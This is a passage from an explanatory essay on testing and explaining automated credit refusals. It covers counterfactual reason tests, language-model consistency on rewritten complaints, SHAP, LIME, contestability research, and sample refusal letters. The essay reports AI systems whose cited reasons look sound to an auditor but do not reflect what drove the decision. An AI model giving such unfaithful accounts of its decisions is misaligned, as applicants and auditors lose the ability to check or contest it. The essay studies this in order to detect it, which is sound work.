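| Model with retrieved evidence | 96% | 83% | 57% |
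| The same, with counterfactual checks | 98% | 88% | 76% |

The second system's citations were real 96% of the time, so it would look good to an auditor who checked only those, but it scored just 57% when the evidence was removed. The third system proposed small changes to each alert, such as removing a link to a high-risk account, and checked whether the recommendation and its rationale changed accordingly.

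These results come from synthetic alerts, and the best system included checks similar to the test it did well on. The software also rejected citations to missing items, which made part of the removal test easier to pass. A high score does not mean that the decisions were right, since only 53% of the alerts that the best system escalated were truly suspicious.

Details that shouldn't matter also need testing. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's public database, each in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, areas, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

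On average, the style made little difference. The gaps between groups in how often they received money were all within half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time from GPT-5-mini. For Jev, a model that returns a probability for each remedy, the rate was 2.6–3.3%. GPT-5-mini's decisions about money varied across the 36 versions for 22.9% of complaints. These differences don't show up in the averages because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

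Wording probably wasn't the only cause. When GPT-4o-mini received identical texts on a later day, it chose a different remedy in 2.8% of cases. That figure counts every change of remedy, so one can't subtract it from the 3.8%. Some rewrites also changed a fact that could matter. Two other models audited a smaller sample and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites for this. Leaving out the flagged rewrites lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

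All three systems responded far more strongly to facts than to style. The difference in effect between adding a documented bank error and recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake was 49 to 387 times the largest style gap. So "we found no evidence of a bank error" could be a true reason for most rejected complaints but an incomplete one for a few where style also affected the decision. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style narrowed GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps, but did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. A firm could instead run several reworded copies of each complaint and have a person decide whenever the results differ.

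### How many notices to test

A lender that sends thousands of notices can't test them all this thoroughly. Suppose it draws n notices at random, tests the main reason in each and finds no failures. The upper 95% bound on p, the share of all its notices that would fail, comes from the same equation as the bound for the 200 replays:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The true failure rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 notices without a failure, or 1% after 300. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

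This works only if the notices are a random sample of those the lender sends. Replaying one applicant's file three hundred times gives a bound only for that file.

When a language model makes the decisions, testing 300 notices with 200 runs of the original file and 200 of the altered one for each notice takes 120,000 runs. Twenty runs of each version are enough to detect an effect as large as that of the debts above, so the lender could start with 12,000 runs and save the longer tests for doubtful cases.

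### Sharing out a score

Many refusals come from a scoring model, a statistical model that estimates risk from an applicant's data. Lenders often use separate software to work out which data mattered. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used methods for this. SHAP gives each feature, or item of data, a share of one applicant's score.

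SHAP uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members that comes from game theory. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model has the applicant's real data only for the features in S. In effect, the method adds her features in every possible order and averages the change in score when feature i is added.

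Suppose an applicant with typical data has a risk score of 20. With our applicant's debts and a typical address, the score is 50. With her address and typical debts, it is 30. With both, it is 80. Her debts add 30 points if they are added before her address and 50 if they are added after it, so their Shapley value is the average, 40. Her address adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 60 points between the typical score and hers.

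Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up feature by feature like this, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. But a lender refuses people whose scores are above a cutoff, and these values don't take the cutoff into account:

| Lender refuses above | With typical debts (score 30) | With a typical address (score 50) | What passes the reason test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Refused | Refused | Only both together |
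| 45 | Approved | Refused | Debts |
| 60 | Approved | Approved | Either one |

The Shapley values are 40 and 20 in every row. If the cutoff is 45 and the lender lists the two largest contributions as its reasons, it will tell the applicant that her address counted against her, although she would still have been refused with a typical address.

### Why the methods disagree

Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly changed copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple model, usually a straight line, to the resulting decisions. It can give two different answers about the same refusal under the 36% limit. If the copies keep her debts within 50 of 1,250, every copy is refused, the line is flat and her debts get a weight of zero. If her debts vary by up to 200 either way, some copies are approved and her debts get a positive weight. LIME is working as intended in both cases, because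 each answer describes a different range of values around hers.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where one method showed that a past bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that the bankruptcy had counted against it. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle the conflict.

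A lender could therefore choose whichever method produces the reasons it is more comfortable giving, without the applicant knowing. The reason test can settle many of these disputes. The lender can check whether the bankruptcy affected the refusal by removing it from the file and running the scoring model again.

### Putting the test in the letter

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people the result of such a test directly. In its example, the lender tells someone that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states the values that led to the result and other values that would have changed it, with everything else held constant. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people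 understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

Ideally, the change is as small as possible, but the smallest change isn't always the most useful. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several alternatives and considering what the person can change. The search for alternatives matters under the lender's later policy, which has an exception for debts about to end. The applicant missed that exception by 8. Lowering her other debts by 8 would have been enough, so a letter that told her to lower them by 98 would have been true but unhelpful.

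People may also infer more from a counterfactual than it supports. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she finishes saving at 34. With a complex model, either assumption can be false.

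One proposal is to add a card that states the limits of the advice given to an applicant. A sample card, based on German credit data, tells an applicant without savings that 100 marks in a savings account would be enough to change the result, provided she doesn't also open a checking account. It warns that changing jobs could alter the result too. The applicant needs these warnings, and they would give an auditor good reason to examine the model more closely.

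### Explanations that satisfy the law but don't help

Several recent papers argue that explanations like these can meet a legal requirement and still leave people no better off. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper published by Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to the gap between legal and machine reasoning. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) describes much current practice as "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply but tell borrowers nothing they can use.

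Górski wants lenders to justify a refusal as well as explain it. The lender would have to list the data that affected the score and also show that legal and procedural norms support the refusal. This would help an applicant dispute the 36% limit itself. But a lender can write a sound justification after the fact for a refusal that had another cause, so a justification doesn't replace the reason test.

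A counterfactual may help an applicant plan her next application but do little to help her overturn the last decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) finds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. An applicant whose true debt payments are 1,150 can spot the mistake if her letter gives the figure as 1,250. But if a scoring model also used the length of her employment and the lender recorded that wrongly, a letter about her debts won't reveal the error.

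Even an explanation that looks absurd may not be enough to overturn a decision. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her file, which leaves open whether it was wrong about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should change a lender's mind by its own standards:

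- The lender had wrong data about her.
- The lender overlooked a fact that would have changed the decision, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- Another model with equally good support reaches a different result for her.

The applicant can supply the first two if the letter lists the data the lender used and invites her to add to it. She can't produce the third, because she has no access to the models. Similarly, Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that someone who learns her risk score was 0.73 can't verify that score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of their own changes on the model, which would at least let them test alternatives.

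*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far when it claims that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This is a reasonable worry about a line that LIME has fitted to a complicated model. It is less convincing for a counterfactual found by running the model itself, because the result is a fact about how the model behaves. That fact may still leave out most of what the applicant wants to know.

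### People invent reasons too

A lender might object that its loan officers couldn't pass the reason test either. There is good evidence that people don't always know why they chose something, much of it reviewed in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

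A loan officer who has studied a file and applied a written policy is better able to explain her decision than someone choosing between identical stockings. Still, she could easily cite an applicant's debts as her reason when the address had put her off. Huang and Grote note the related objection that strict demands on algorithms may create a double standard between them and traditional ways of deciding.

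Barez and colleagues replied that we can cross-examine people against documents. Officials are also responsible for their answers. If an officer says that she refuses anyone above 36%, her employer can hold her to it, and she may face consequences for giving a false account. A model can answer questions too, but it can't bear responsibility, so the lender and its staff remain responsible.

This reply doesn't show that questioning reveals the true cause, since the shoppers were asked directly about position and still answered wrongly. A model is easier to test because an auditor can run the same file 200 times with a different address, whereas an officer would remember the file after the first time. To test officers, a lender has to compare many similar files or slip matched fictitious applications into their work. The evidence on human reasons therefore seems to support testing officers more,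 but it doesn't justify any cut in the testing of models.

An officer's responsibility for refusing a loan also means little if she only signs what the model wrote. She should be able to say what would have led her to approve the loan, and her past decisions should be consistent with her answer.

### A bad notice and a good one

Here is a bad notice for the refusal under the original policy:

> We are sorry that we cannot currently offer you a loan. We used our system to carefully assess your full financial profile. The main factors included your existing commitments, credit history and residential stability. Improving in these areas may strengthen a future application.

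Only the first of the letter's three factors passes the reason test, because no rule in the policy uses her credit history or her address. She might put off moving house for a year to look more stable, which would not help her next application. The letter also leaves out the figure of 1,250, so she can't check whether it is correct.

A good notice could read as follows, with whatever else the law requires added to it:

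> We have refused your loan application because your monthly debt payments are above our limit of 36% of your income. Your application gives your monthly income as 3,200, and the credit agency named below reports monthly debt payments of 1,250, which is 39.1% of that income. On the same income, we would have approved your application if your debt payments had been 1,152 or less, which is 98 lower. We did not use any other information. A computer program applied our lending policy, and no member of staff reviewed the result. If either figure is wrong, or if we should know about something else, you can send us evidence. A member of staff will check it and can change the decision.

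An auditor can check every sentence of this letter against the lender's records, except the offer of a review. The rule trace contains both figures, the ratio and the limit, and rerunning the rules with 1,152 confirms the third paragraph. The log must show where the two figures came from and that nobody reviewed the refusal.

If a language model had made the decision, the lender couldn't say that it used no other information. Based on the invented results from the 200 runs, an honest letter would say that the system would probably have approved her with debt payments of 1,152, and that her address had made a refusal more likely. A lender that would be embarrassed to tell her about the address should remove it from the model's input, check that nothing else in the file reveals it, and decide the application again.
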